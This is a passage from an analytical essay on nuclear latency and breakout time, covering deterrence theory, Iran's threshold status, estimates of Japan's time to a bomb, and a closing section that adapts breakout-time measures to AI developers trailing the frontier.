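| Weapon work | None | Perhaps theory, or research that has other uses | Work with no other use, such as preparing a test site |

Secrecy is probably the most useful of these signs. In Fuhrmann and Tkach's data, purely civilian plants tended to be open from the start, while every state that built a plant in secret arguably had a dedicated weapons program. The US government seems to react to secrecy too. Mattiacci and colleagues found that it made fewer cooperative overtures to states with secret laboratory or pilot plants, but more to states with open laboratory plants.

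It is hard to tell a state that is hedging from one with a slow weapons program, because the same scientists could be doing the same work in both, and outsiders can observe laboratory work much more easily than a decision to build a bomb. In 2024 American and Israeli intelligence detected Iranian research on computer modeling, explosives and metals that could help in building a weapon. US officials thought the research would narrow the gaps in Iran's knowledge, but they did not consider it a renewed weapons program because they saw no decision to build a bomb.

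The political scientist Vipin Narang divides hedgers into three types. A technical hedger builds up a nuclear industry that could later support a weapon. An insurance hedger keeps the option of building a weapon in case a threat grows or an ally abandons it. A hard hedger has many pieces of a weapons program in place and is waiting only for a political decision. Narang divides states that have decided to build a weapon into sprinters, which race openly, hiders, which work in secret, and sheltered pursuers, which count on a powerful country to tolerate the program.

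Brewer classes Iran from 2023 to 2025 as a hard hedger. It could make weapon-grade uranium, it had done theoretical work on weapons and practical work on missiles, and its mainstream politicians were debating whether to build a bomb. If a hard hedger decided to build one, other governments would have much less time to react than if a technical hedger did.

### Weaponless deterrence and virtual arsenals

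Leaders have a reason to stop short of a bomb if they think the ability to build one already protects them. The best-known version of this idea began as a disarmament proposal in Jonathan Schell's *The Abolition* (1984), which suggested that the nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the means to rebuild them. If one country attacked another, the victim could rearm and strike back. Schell called this weaponless deterrence. He thought it would make aggression as pointless as existing arsenals did, while reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war.

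In the 1990s Michael Mazarr and others developed the idea under the name "virtual nuclear arsenals". According to *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Mazarr thought it offered "enormous potential" but admitted that analysis of it was still rudimentary.

Critics replied that any serious crisis would start a race to rearm. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, expected that states "would hasten to equip themselves with nuclear weapons" for fear that a rival would do so first. Thomas Schelling had pointed out in 1962 that a government with this fear might even start a war to stop its rival from rearming. How much a state could gain by moving first depends on three times:

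**head start = time before the rival notices + rival's rearmament time − own rearmament time**

If both states need three months to build a bomb, and the rival notices and starts its own after two weeks, the first state will be the only one of the two with a bomb for two weeks. If the rival needs six months, that lead grows to three and a half months.

Supporters of virtual arsenals can answer that governments could design the system to keep the head start short. They could aim for equal rearmament times, watch each other closely, and spread out and protect their plants so that the first state to rearm couldn't destroy the other's. Leaders would then know that a race would only restore the old standoff. This could work in theory, but governments would have to trust estimates of rearmament time to within weeks, and the record of past estimates doesn't justify nearly that much precision. Sir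 Michael Quinlan, a former British defence official, also doubted that every leader would look far enough ahead, and thought it imprudent to count on "a world-wide and long-sighted wisdom".

That debate was about a world in which everyone had disarmed, so it doesn't settle whether a country such as Japan gains anything from latency today. A latent capability could still make an attacker hesitate, even if it is a poor substitute for an arsenal.

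### Fuhrmann's theory

Matthew Fuhrmann's theory of latent deterrence tries to explain when it works. A deterrent threat of any kind needs the means to hurt the other side and some chance that the state would use them. It also needs a believable promise not to use them if the other side holds back. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes three ways in which a state without a bomb might make such a threat:

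| Mechanism | What the attacker has to fear | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proliferation | The state will respond by building a bomb | In 1961 President Nasser said Egypt would get nuclear weapons if Israel did |
| Delayed attack | The state will build a bomb during the conflict and use it | China or North Korea might expect this of Japan in a long war |
| Doubt | The state may already have a bomb | In 1991 the American commander in the Gulf War worried that Iraq had one |

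These examples show how the threats are meant to work, but they are weaker evidence that the threats succeed. Israel built its bomb despite Nasser's warning, and the American-led coalition went ahead with its ground war against Iraq.

The main weakness of all three is delay, though it matters less when the attacker thinks a bomb may already exist. An attacker may not think far enough ahead to see the danger, may expect to win or destroy the program before the bomb is ready, or may not care much about a distant cost. Fuhrmann makes this argument in words, but a simple inequality captures most of it. The threat deters an attack only if

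**B < p × C × d<sup>t</sup>**

Here *B* is what the attacker expects to gain, *C* is the harm the punishment would do to the attacker, *p* is the chance that the punishment will happen, *t* is the delay in years, and *d* is a number below 1 by which the attacker discounts that harm for each year of delay. Suppose *C* is 100, *p* is one half and *d* is 0.8. A state one year from a bomb threatens an expected harm of 40, and a state five years away threatens only about 16. An attacker who expected to gain 30 would leave the first state alone and attack the second. In practice *p* would also fall with a longer delay, because the attacker would have more chances to stop the program.

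Carrying out a threat to build a bomb would also hurt the state that made it, which makes the threat less believable. Building a bomb costs a lot of money and can bring sanctions, and a state that has built one can no longer use the threat of doing so. Even having the capability can be dangerous. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps found 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered attacking another's nuclear plants.

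Fuhrmann argues that three conditions make success more likely. The first is having the means to make fissile material and having rivals know it. This shortens the delay, and the plants are usually spread over several sites, which makes them harder to destroy. Because enrichment and reprocessing plants are expensive and can anger other governments, building them also suggests that a state is serious about its options. Fuhrmann compares Argentina and Belgium in the early 1980s. He thinks Belgium might have won a race to build a bomb, but other governments worried about Argentina because it had an active program. Counting only operating plants is a questionable way to measure speed, but a more sensible way to measure what rivals notice.

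The second condition is high stakes, such as a threat to the country's survival. When Russian military planes briefly entered Japanese airspace in January 2006, nobody would have believed that Japan would build a bomb in response, so its latency could not have deterred the flight.

The third condition is restraint, which means convincing others that the state will not build a bomb unless someone attacks it. A rival that expects the bomb anyway gains nothing by holding back and may have a reason to strike early. A state can reassure others by keeping its treaty commitments and avoiding work useful only for weapons. The drawback is that rivals will be less likely to suspect it already has a bomb.

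| Can make fissile material? | High stakes? | Restraint? | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | Either | Either | Deterrence fails |
| Yes | No | Either | Deterrence fails because the threat isn't believable |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Threats of proliferation or delayed attack may work |
| Yes | Yes | No | Delayed attack or doubt may work, but the risk of being attacked is higher |

Fuhrmann expects the benefits to be small and unreliable even when all three conditions hold. That prediction is sensible, but it means no single failure can refute the theory.

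### Using latency to bargain

Some governments threaten to build a bomb to win concessions, which is harder than deterring an attack. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe, 2017) argues that there is a "sweet spot" for getting concessions from Washington, around the point where a state becomes able to produce fissile material. The state needs enough nuclear capacity to make its threat believable, but not so much that it can't convince anyone it will stop if it gets what it wants.

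Fuhrmann and Volpe therefore disagree about states that are very close to a bomb. Fuhrmann expects states to gain influence in general as they get closer, and thinks those that are very close can still signal peaceful intentions through treaties and inspections. Volpe thinks a believable signal requires too great a sacrifice by then. He developed this argument about bargaining, but suggests that the same tension may affect deterrence.

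### Do latent states face fewer disputes?

Fuhrmann and Tkach tested whether latency deters military disputes, using data from 1945 to 2000. Each row covered two countries in one year, and each pair appeared twice so that either country could be the possible challenger. The outcome was whether the challenger started a militarized dispute with the target. They added latency to an existing statistical model by Gartzke and Jo, which accounted for other influences on conflict. A target counted as latent if it had no nuclear weapons and passed their usual test of one operating plant.

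With the other variables held at their averages, a latent target was nearly 40 percent less likely to face a dispute. This is a relative reduction in a rare event, so a yearly risk of 10 in 10,000 for a pair of countries, for example, would fall to about 6 in 10,000. The association remained when Fuhrmann and Tkach accounted for active weapons programs, which had no clear effect on whether a state became a target. Latent challengers at first seemed 77 percent more likely to start disputes, but that result was no longer statistically significant once the model included weapons programs.

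Fuhrmann and Tkach call their findings "far from definitive" because they found a correlation but could not show that latency caused the lower risk. Countries that build these plants differ from others in many ways, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they measure.

The test also fits the theory badly in two ways. It gives laboratory plants the same weight as industrial ones, and its dispute data include minor incidents. A later version of the data, for example, lists the Russian flight over Japan. By Fuhrmann's own later argument, latency shouldn't deter such incidents. If much of the 40 percent came from small plants or minor incidents, something other than fear of a bomb was probably responsible.

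Mehta and Whitlark (2017) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*. Using several measures of latency and a range of military and bargaining outcomes, they found that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They predicted that the latency Iran kept under the 2015 deal would more likely harm its economy and security than help them.

Fuhrmann's later work could reconcile these results. According to a summary of his book, latent states with restrained programs tend to gain diplomatic and strategic benefits, while states that actively pursue weapons face opposition and sometimes preventive strikes. A study that combined the two groups could find benefits, harm or no effect, depending on the mix. But restraint isn't randomly assigned either. Countries on good terms with their neighbors find it easier to be restrained, and they would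 probably face fewer threats even without nuclear plants.

### Iran as a test

Iran was a threshold state during the regional war that began in October 2023, and its leaders openly tried to use that status. Brewer's *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* suggests this seemed to work for about six months. The United States talked its European allies out of censuring Iran at the IAEA in November 2023 and again in March 2024, partly because it feared that Iran would respond by expanding its nuclear program. When Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, was asked on television in January 2024 whether it was time to build nuclear weapons, he replied, "I think we have achieved such deterrence."

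In April 2024 Israel struck Iran's consulate in Syria, and Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel. While Iran waited for Israel's response, the officer in charge of protecting its nuclear sites warned that Iran would rethink its nuclear doctrine if Israel attacked them. Other officials made similar threats. Iran had never tried so openly to deter an attack by suggesting it might build a bomb. Israel destroyed air defenses that protected a nuclear site but did not strike the site itself, so Iranian officials may have believed the threat had worked.

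Iran's position then got much worse. In September Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally, and in October it bombed Iran's missile factories and its best air defenses. Iranian officials made fewer nuclear threats that autumn, even though an attack on the nuclear sites was probably more likely than in April. Brewer infers that they had come to see the threats as counterproductive. Israel and the United States bombed the nuclear sites in June 2025. On February 28, 2026 they attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to *The Fallout from the Failure of Israeli and Iranian Deterrence* (Middle East Institute, NUS).

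Even the early successes may have had little to do with latency. The United States wanted to prevent a regional war and had other reasons to avoid provoking Iran. Israel did not attack Iran's enrichment plants in October 2024, but Brewer thinks American pressure explains this better than fear of an Iranian bomb. It attacked them less than eight months later, when a different American president did not object.

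One reading of these events is that latency failed as a deterrent. *The Stunning Failure of Iranian Deterrence*, a March 2026 Foreign Affairs essay reposted by QOSHE, argues that Iran was close enough to a bomb to provoke an attack but too far from one to deter attackers. It also blames openness, since inspectors' reports and Iran's own announcements gave its enemies a good idea of what they would be attacking. Brewer adds that Iran arguably met all three of Fuhrmann's conditions, so under that theory its deterrence had a good chance of success.

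The other reading is that Iran was well past what Volpe calls the sweet spot and failed to reassure anyone. It had uranium close to weapon grade, its officials talked about changing its nuclear doctrine, and its scientists were secretly working on problems that a weapons program would need to solve. PISM reports that Israel saw Iran's capabilities as a growing threat to its existence.

These readings differ mainly over what restraint means. Brewer says Iran met the condition because its leaders had not decided to build a weapon, and American and Israeli intelligence both believed that Khamenei had not approved one. Fuhrmann, writing in August 2026, describes the condition as being able to reassure others that a country "is not bent on arming". Iran seems to have met Brewer's version without reassuring its enemies.

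The second reading fits the evidence better, but it risks circular reasoning, because if any attack counts as proof that reassurance had failed, no attack could ever count against the theory. The best evidence would be what Israeli leaders privately believed before June 2025. Their public statements suggest that they were not reassured. Prime Minister Netanyahu defended the strikes by saying that Iran might have been a year or only a few months from a weapon.

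Other hedgers can take little comfort from this reading, because the uranium stock and weapons research that made Iran's threat believable also made its assurances hard to believe. Neither reading accounts for Iran's conventional weakness, which Brewer considers a large part of the explanation. By 2025 Israel had little reason to fear Hezbollah's rockets and had seen how little damage Iran's missiles did. None of Fuhrmann's three conditions covers this weakness, even though a state that can't defend its plants for a few months can't count on finishing a bomb.

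Two months before the first strikes, Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, named Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as particularly well placed to benefit from nuclear latency. He stood by that choice in August 2026, because all three can make fissile material and few people think they are building a bomb. He also called the path to influence through latency "rocky and uncertain". His choice follows from the theory but will be hard to test, because all three countries are American allies. If nobody attacks them, the main reason may be the alliance rather than their latency.

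### When a hedger changes its mind

An attack can also change the intentions an analyst is trying to judge. In January 2025 US intelligence already thought pressure was growing on Khamenei to restart the weapons program. After the second round of strikes began, PISM expected Iran to avoid drastic steps in the short term but thought it might be more inclined to seek an arsenal later. The Foreign Affairs essay predicted that a surviving hostile government would probably conclude that staying at the threshold was more dangerous than crossing it, and would work in greater secrecy.

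If US intelligence was right in July 2026 that Khamenei's son and successor was seeking a warhead, Iran has stopped hedging, and the attacks may have contributed to the decision they were meant to prevent. The US judgment in spring 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon could have been correct and still a poor guide to Iran's intentions a year later.

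## Estimating Japan's time to a bomb

Japan is probably the best-known example of a state that could build a nuclear weapon and has chosen not to. Fuhrmann wrote in August 2026 that everyone understands Japan could build one quickly, but he gave no figure. Outsiders often say it would take six months to a year. In 2006 a Japanese newspaper described an internal government study that estimated at least three to five years.

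### Plutonium and plants

Japan owned about 44.4 metric tons of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). More than three-quarters of it was in Britain and France, which had separated it from Japanese spent fuel under contract.

| Location | Separated plutonium | Significant quantities, at 8 kg each |
| --- | --- | --- |
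| Reprocessing plants in Japan | 3.8 tons | About 470 |
| Fuel fabrication plant in Japan | 3.9 tons | About 490 |
| Reactors and research sites in Japan | 2.2 tons | About 280 |
| **Total in Japan** | **9.9 tons** | **About 1,240** |
| Britain | 21.7 tons | About 2,710 |
| France | 12.8 tons | About 1,600 |
| **Total** | **44.4 tons** | **About 5,550** |

An estimate of Japan's time to a bomb should count only the 9.9 tons of plutonium held in Japan. The plutonium abroad normally comes back as finished reactor fuel, and Britain and France could stop the shipments if they suspected a weapons program. In 2025 about 1.3 tons arrived from France in this form, so the domestic stock grew even though Japan did no reprocessing that year.

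With that much separated plutonium at home, Japan already has a breakout time of zero, so the measure that dominates debate about Iran is not useful for Japan. People disagree about how long Japan would take to build the weapon itself, and whether this particular plutonium would be good enough for one.

Japan has another 201 tons of plutonium in spent fuel. To separate much of it, Japan needs its large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in the north. Construction began in 1993 and was due to finish in 1997. The operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, has since postponed completion 27 times, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). The plant processed about 425 tons of spent fuel in trials but has not run since 2013, and its main processes are shut down, according to Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited's *原子燃料サイクル施設の現状* (2026) (Current State of the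 Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities).

The current deadline for completing the reprocessing plant is the end of March 2027. The prefecture's governor says the plant "will definitely be delayed" again, though the national government still stood by the date in May. In June 2026, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited expected to spend another three to four months just preparing an amended application to the safety regulator, according to its *再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた進捗状況* (Progress toward Completion of the Reprocessing Plant, 2026).

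If Rokkasho opens on time, it should recover 0.6 tons of plutonium in the year to March 2028 and 1.4 tons in the following year, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *On the Revised Medium-Term Implementation Plan for Spent Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing* (2026). The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) gives a planned rate of 3.2 tons a year by fiscal 2030. This plutonium would do little to speed up a first weapon, because Japan already has more than a thousand times the material it would need. Some of the plant's delays came from equipment failures, but the recent ones came from a civilian safety review that a government rushing to build a bomb might bypass, so the delays don't show that Japan would be slow in an emergency.

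Enrichment gets less attention, although the company's centrifuge plant, also at Rokkasho, can do 150,000 SWU a year, more than twice what Iran had before the 2025 strikes. At Heinonen's figure of 5,000 SWU for one significant quantity, enrichment would take 12 days. But the plant makes reactor fuel, so the actual time would depend almost entirely on set-up time, for which there is no good public figure.

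The company plans to triple this capacity in fiscal 2028. In October 2025 it took on government-funded research into enriching uranium beyond the level ordinary power reactors need, to fuel a planned gas-cooled reactor. A stock of that fuel would shorten the uranium route to a bomb, as a stock of enriched uranium did for Iran, but so far the work is only research.

### Where "six months" came from

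In *How Long For Japan To Build A Deterrent?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006), the nonproliferation specialist Jeffrey Lewis tried to find the origin of the six-month figure. He found many people repeating it but nobody who had calculated it. The oldest printed example he found was from 1986, when the Guardian quoted an unnamed "local expert".

A follow-up, Arms Control Wonk's *N Minus Six Months* (2007), traced the idea back another ten years. The journalist Richard Halloran had written that a Japanese strategic thinker described Japan as "N minus six months", meaning six months from a bomb once its leaders decided to build one. Halloran's footnote cites conversations in 1976, 1990 and 1991. He mentioned the figure only in passing, because he was arguing that Japan could build a bomb but did not want to.

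A more exact version puts the time at 183 days, or half a year rounded up. In 2005 Forbes attributed it to a Japanese defense official who had "recently" answered a question. Earlier articles, several of them Chinese, had attributed it to a Japanese official or politician in a 1995 magazine, but they disagreed about which magazine. Lewis never found the original and began to doubt that it existed.

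Of the writers Lewis checked, only Ariel Levite, who put Japan "within a few months" of a weapon, cited evidence. His source was a January 1994 Sunday Times story about a secret British defense ministry report. According to the story, Japan had all the parts for a weapon, and possibly a finished bomb that lacked only plutonium. If that were true, six months would be more than enough time. But the story gave no such figure, and Lewis thought Levite had not examined how credible it was.

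Lewis compared "six months" to the number forty in the Bible, a conventional figure that nobody should take literally. That comparison seems fair. Wohlstetter's team at least gave a basis for its 1977 estimate of one year. It listed the remaining steps and assumed that Japan would work on them in parallel.

### The reported government study

On December 25, 2006, about eleven weeks after North Korea's first nuclear test, the conservative daily Sankei Shimbun published a summary of an internal document called "On the Possibility of Developing Nuclear Weapons Domestically". The document was dated September 20, nearly three weeks before the test, according to an Associated Press story quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *How long would it take Japan?* (2006). Even so, writers often describe it as a response to the test.

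Lewis (2006), in *The Sankei Article on Japanese Nukes*, gives the main points in Japanese and English:

- A prototype of a small warhead would take at least three to five years and cost 200 to 300 billion yen (about $1.7 to $2.5 billion at the time).
- Expanding Japan's enrichment plant to make the material was unrealistic, and reprocessing spent fuel from its power reactors would not provide it either.
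- The quickest route was plutonium from a graphite-moderated reactor, a type suited to making weapons material.

According to the blogger Robot Economist's rough *Translation of the Sankei article on the Japanese nuclear industry* (2006), Japan would have had to build that reactor and expand its reprocessing plants. The article also mentioned gaps in the knowledge needed to miniaturize a warhead.

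This estimate has a clearer basis than the six-month one, but the evidence for it is also thin. The government's chief spokesman, Yasuhisa Shiozaki, denied that the document existed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Japan looked into developing nuclear warhead*. AFP's *Japan Needs Three To Five Years To Build Nukes* (2006) pointed out that the document also contradicted official statements that Japan could arm quickly but chose not to. One of Lewis's readers speculated that officials had leaked it deliberately to press China to deal with North Korea before Japan acted.

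American intelligence had reached the same figure in 1967, when it estimated that Japan would need three to five years to develop a warhead for a ballistic missile. Lewis took the agreement as support for the longer estimate. The agreement is also slightly odd, because Japan's nuclear power industry had barely begun in 1967 and was one of the world's largest by 2006. An estimate that stayed the same through 39 years of industrial growth must depend mostly on something else, such as developing the warhead, or on a decision not to use what the industry produces.

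Jane Vaynman, another contributor to the blog, doubted that Japan would need so long. She noted that the United States and the Soviet Union had each taken about four years from scratch, whereas Japan already had plenty of fissile material and an advanced nuclear industry. The cost and the several hundred engineers were also small compared with the $20 billion and 5,000 workers that Rokkasho had needed. She was right that money was no obstacle. But her other example, South Africa, spent three years on the weapon alone, from the start of intensive design work in 1974 until it was ready in 1977 for a test that used no bomb material. Japan should be faster, but three years is much longer than six months.

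### Would plutonium from power reactors work?

The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the less of its plutonium is plutonium-239, the isotope weapon designers prefer. Power companies leave fuel in for a long time to get the most electricity from it. About two-thirds of the plutonium held in Japan is fissile, meaning plutonium-239 or plutonium-241.

The Sankei summary rules this material out. A 2003 study by Jeffrey Thompson and Benjamin Self also excluded it and concluded that Japan was still "far" from a weapons capability. On this view, Japan's large stock is almost irrelevant, and the time to a weapon includes building a new reactor, running it and reprocessing its fuel. According to figures from Zentner and colleagues, reproduced by Sagan, all six countries that wanted graphite-moderated production reactors succeeded, taking 2 to 11 years to make significant quantities of plutonium. Three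 to five years would be fairly quick by that standard.

Others think Japan could use the plutonium it already has. The IAEA applies the same 8 kg threshold to plutonium from power reactors, and Wohlstetter's team counted Japan among the states with full access to fissile material. In 1977 the United States disclosed that it had successfully tested a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962, though it has not published the exact composition. If the existing stock is usable, Japan can skip the reactor, and its time to a bomb depends only on the weapon work.

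The American test is strong evidence that such a weapon is possible, but it doesn't show that Japan would choose to build one. Lewis argued that an official who proposes to spend billions and overturn national policy will want to "do the job right", with better material and a warhead designed to fit its missile. A government that wanted to deter North Korea would have good reason to think this way, but one that only wanted to show it had a bomb might not.

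### How much of the gap comes from the endpoint

The short estimates are for "a nuclear weapon" of no particular kind, while the long ones are for a missile warhead. But the two assumptions, about the warhead and about the plutonium, interact, because Japan could do most of the weapon work while it built a reactor. Suppose, with invented figures, that new plutonium would take four years, a crude device six months and a missile warhead two and a half years. If Japan did everything in parallel and the existing plutonium were ready to use, the totals would be:

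| Plutonium used | Crude device | Missile warhead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing stock | 6 months | 2½ years |
| From a new reactor | 4 years | 4 years |

In this example, if Japan uses its existing plutonium, building a missile warhead instead of a crude device accounts for two years of the three-and-a-half-year gap. If Japan chooses to use new plutonium, the type of weapon doesn't affect the timing, because either one would have to wait for the reactor. Simply subtracting time from the 2006 study's estimate to allow for a less ambitious weapon would therefore give the wrong answer, since most of the delay may come from the choice of material.

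### What the short estimates leave out

Six months is at best an estimate of the engineering time Japan would need if it had no inspectors, voters or allies to deal with. Some of these constraints mainly make Japan less likely to decide to build a bomb, and others would slow the work after it decided.

All nuclear material in Japan is under IAEA safeguards, with the additional protocol in force. In June 2026 the agency concluded that all of it had remained in peaceful use in 2025. The year's unexplained difference at the reprocessing plants was 3.2 kg out of 3.8 tons of plutonium, less than half of the 8 kg that the IAEA defines as a significant quantity. Japan's Cabinet Office attributes such differences to measurement error and material stuck to equipment. With accounting this close, removing enough plutonium for a bomb would be hard to hide for long. If Japan instead left the NPT lawfully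 before touching its plutonium, the required ninety days' notice alone would take up half of a six-month timeline.

Japanese law also limits nuclear energy to peaceful purposes. *Japan to revise national security policy, weaken postwar non-nuclear commitments* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the ruling coalition has a supermajority in the lower house. The coalition might therefore have the votes to change the law if its members agreed, but a public debate in parliament would warn other governments, possibly months before any work began.

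Public opinion is a larger obstacle. In an Asahi Shimbun poll in April 2026, 75 percent of respondents wanted to keep Japan's non-nuclear principles and 21 percent wanted to revise them (Johnson, 2026, *Japan ‘cannot avoid’ nuclear weapons debate, defense chief Koizumi says*). Scientists might also refuse to take part. In 2006 an expert told the Russian news agency TASS that the overwhelming majority of Japanese nuclear physicists opposed a bomb. Vaynman replied that if the public changed its mind, the physicists probably would too.

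Japan also has few energy resources of its own, as the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *Outlook for the Nuclear Fuel Cycle toward the Next Generation* notes, and foreign suppliers could stop selling it reactor fuel. A cutoff would do more harm if Japan's nuclear plans succeed. The government wants to replace up to five reactors by the 2040s and as many as 14 by the 2050s, according to *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026), a Japan Times article reposted by nuclear-news. Losing fuel would not delay a bomb much, since Japan already has the plutonium, but the risk of losing it gives Japan a stronger reason not to build one.

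The American alliance could either encourage Japan to build a bomb or discourage it. Japan relies on US nuclear weapons for protection, and doubts about that protection are probably the strongest reason it could have for wanting its own. But starting a program could put the alliance at risk before Japan had a weapon, when it would be most exposed.

Finally, Japan has no nuclear test site. Wohlstetter's one-year estimate included time to prepare and carry out a test, but none of the remarks Lewis collected about a six-month timeline mentions one. Japan could skip the test, but it would then have to rely on an unproven warhead.

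### The debate over the non-nuclear principles

Since 1967 Japanese governments have pledged not to produce, possess or host nuclear weapons. In December 2025 a senior official advising Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi on security caused an uproar by giving his personal opinion that Japan should have them. In July 2026 Defense Minister Shinjiro Koizumi called nuclear weapons a topic "we cannot avoid", which Johnson describes as a rare step for a serving cabinet member. The remarks worried China and Russia, according to Kommersant's *Япония позволила себе табуированную лексику* (2026).

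Takaichi's position is ambiguous. At the Hiroshima and Nagasaki commemorations in August, she said Japan "maintains" the principles but would not say whether its revised security documents would affirm them. In a 2024 book, she disclosed that as a minister in 2022 she had objected to a line in the national security strategy that promised no change to the policy. These details come from nuclear-news' *Takaichi, the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, and a Strained US Nuclear Umbrella* (2026), a repost from The Diplomat. According to Rahman, whose article criticizes the plan, the ruling party said on November 23 that the revision would be finished by the end of the year.

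According to the Diplomat article, the immediate question is whether to allow American nuclear-capable forces on Japanese soil, not whether to build a Japanese bomb. Dropping the ban on hosting them would not change Japan's time to a bomb, and might make a Japanese bomb less likely by making American protection more convincing. Dropping the pledge not to produce nuclear weapons would matter more, because officials could then study them more openly, though the NPT and Japanese law would still forbid building them. The debate is a reason to raise somewhat the probability that Japan will eventually decide to build a bomb, but not to shorten the estimate of how long the work would take.

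### The estimates compared

| Estimate | Who made it | Endpoint | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | Unnamed Japanese strategist, 1976 | "A nuclear weapon" | None stated |
| 183 days | Unnamed official or politician, reportedly 1995 | "A nuclear weapon" | None stated |
| 1 year | Wohlstetter's team, 1977 | First bomb, with a test | Japan has usable material and does all the steps in parallel |
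| 3–5 years | US intelligence, 1967 | Warhead for a ballistic missile | Much the same arguments as in 2006, according to Lewis |
| At least 3–5 years | Government study reported by Sankei, 2006 | Prototype of a small warhead | Japan builds a new reactor for the plutonium |

One to two years seems a more reasonable estimate than six months for Japan to build a crude device from existing plutonium. In 2022 US officials estimated that Iran would need about a year for weaponization. Iran had once run a warhead program, but there is no good evidence that Japan has. Japan's stronger industry could make up some of that difference. Three to five years is still the best published estimate for a missile warhead, although the reasons given for ruling out enrichment are dated. The enrichment plant often broke down in 2006, but its operator began using a new type of centrifuge in 2012.

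More evidence could settle some of the disagreement. The text of the 2006 study would show whether its experts thought power-reactor plutonium could not work in a bomb or was merely unsuitable for a missile warhead. The summaries conflict on this point, since TASS reported the same experts as saying Japan had enough plutonium for thousands of warheads. An engineering review of the enrichment plant could provide a range for the missing set-up time. The IAEA's finding of no undeclared nuclear activities already counts against the 1994 story of a nearly finished bomb, though parts that contain no nuclear material are harder for inspectors to find. No document or inspection can show which weapon a future Japanese government would want, or how much risk it would accept to get one sooner.

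## Defining breakout time for AI developers that are behind

Governments and companies also want to know how soon a follower could catch up in artificial intelligence. The frontier is the capability of the most advanced AI models at a given date, and three American companies are at the frontier, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Among the followers, analysts watch Chinese developers and the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, most closely. These groups overlap because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

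Analysts usually give a follower's distance from the leader in months, so a model might be "six months behind". This means that the leader was at the same level six months ago. It isn't a breakout time, because it doesn't measure how long the follower will need to reach a given level.

### Lag, time to a capability and time to parity

Three quantities are easy to confuse:

**lag = today's date − the date when the leader first had the follower's present capability**

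**time to a fixed capability = distance to that capability ÷ the follower's speed**

**time to parity = gap between leader and follower ÷ (follower's speed − leader's speed)**

Time to parity has no answer unless the follower is faster than the leader, because otherwise the gap never closes.

Suppose a test measures capability in points, the follower is 6 points behind, and both developers advance 12 points a year. The lag is six months, because the leader had the follower's present score six months ago. The follower never catches up with the leader, but it will reach a threshold 3 points above the leader's present score in nine months, because that threshold is 9 points above the follower's present score. In the table, only the follower's speed changes.

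| Follower's speed | Lag today | Time to a threshold 3 points above the leader | Time to parity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 points a year | 6 months | 13½ months | Never |
| 12 points a year | 6 months | 9 months | Never |
| 16 points a year | 6 months | 6¾ months | 18 months |
| 24 points a year | 6 months | 4½ months | 6 months |

The lag is the same in every row because it depends only on the leader's past. The leader would pass the threshold in three months. A follower that keeps pace would pass it six months later, so in this one case the lag predicts how far behind the leader the follower will be.

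The time a developer needs to reach a fixed capability is the closest match to nuclear breakout time, which is the enrichment work still needed divided by the work a state's plants can do in a year. But test points are a less consistent unit than the separative work unit used for enrichment, which is a physical amount of work. Test designers decide what a point is worth, so nobody knows whether the next 10 points will take as much effort as the last 10.

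Time to parity is the most sensitive to error of the three, because calculating it means dividing by the difference between two uncertain speeds. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one index. On that index, OpenAI rose from 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 158.2 with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, or 11.6 points a year. The Chinese company Moonshot rose from 145.6 in November 2025 to 151.6 in April 2026, or 13.3 points a year. At those speeds, Moonshot would catch up in about four years. But Alibaba had already released an open-weight model that scored 145.8 in July 2025. Measured from that model, open-weight progress was only about 8 points a year, too slow to ever catch up with OpenAI. Each score has an error range several points wide, so neither estimate is very reliable.

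### Does AI have anything like a first bomb?

Nuclear breakout time works as a measure because its target is fixed. The amount of material a state needs for one weapon doesn't depend on how many warheads the United States has. A state also gets much of the benefit from its first bomb or first few, without matching the leader's arsenal. Pakistan, for example, chose to slow its program in 1989, when it had far fewer weapons than either superpower.

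Like nuclear weapons, some AI capabilities seem dangerous once they reach a certain level, even if a rival's are better. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models on a simulated attack on a corporate network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In July 2026 it tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 jointly with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, but completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The assessment concludes that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it initial access, which puts those companies in danger whether or not a better model exists.

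Commercial users may also care about a fixed level of capability, since a company that needs a model to sort invoices has little reason to pay for the best one. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that cost, customization and near-frontier performance were driving American companies to adopt Chinese open-weight models.

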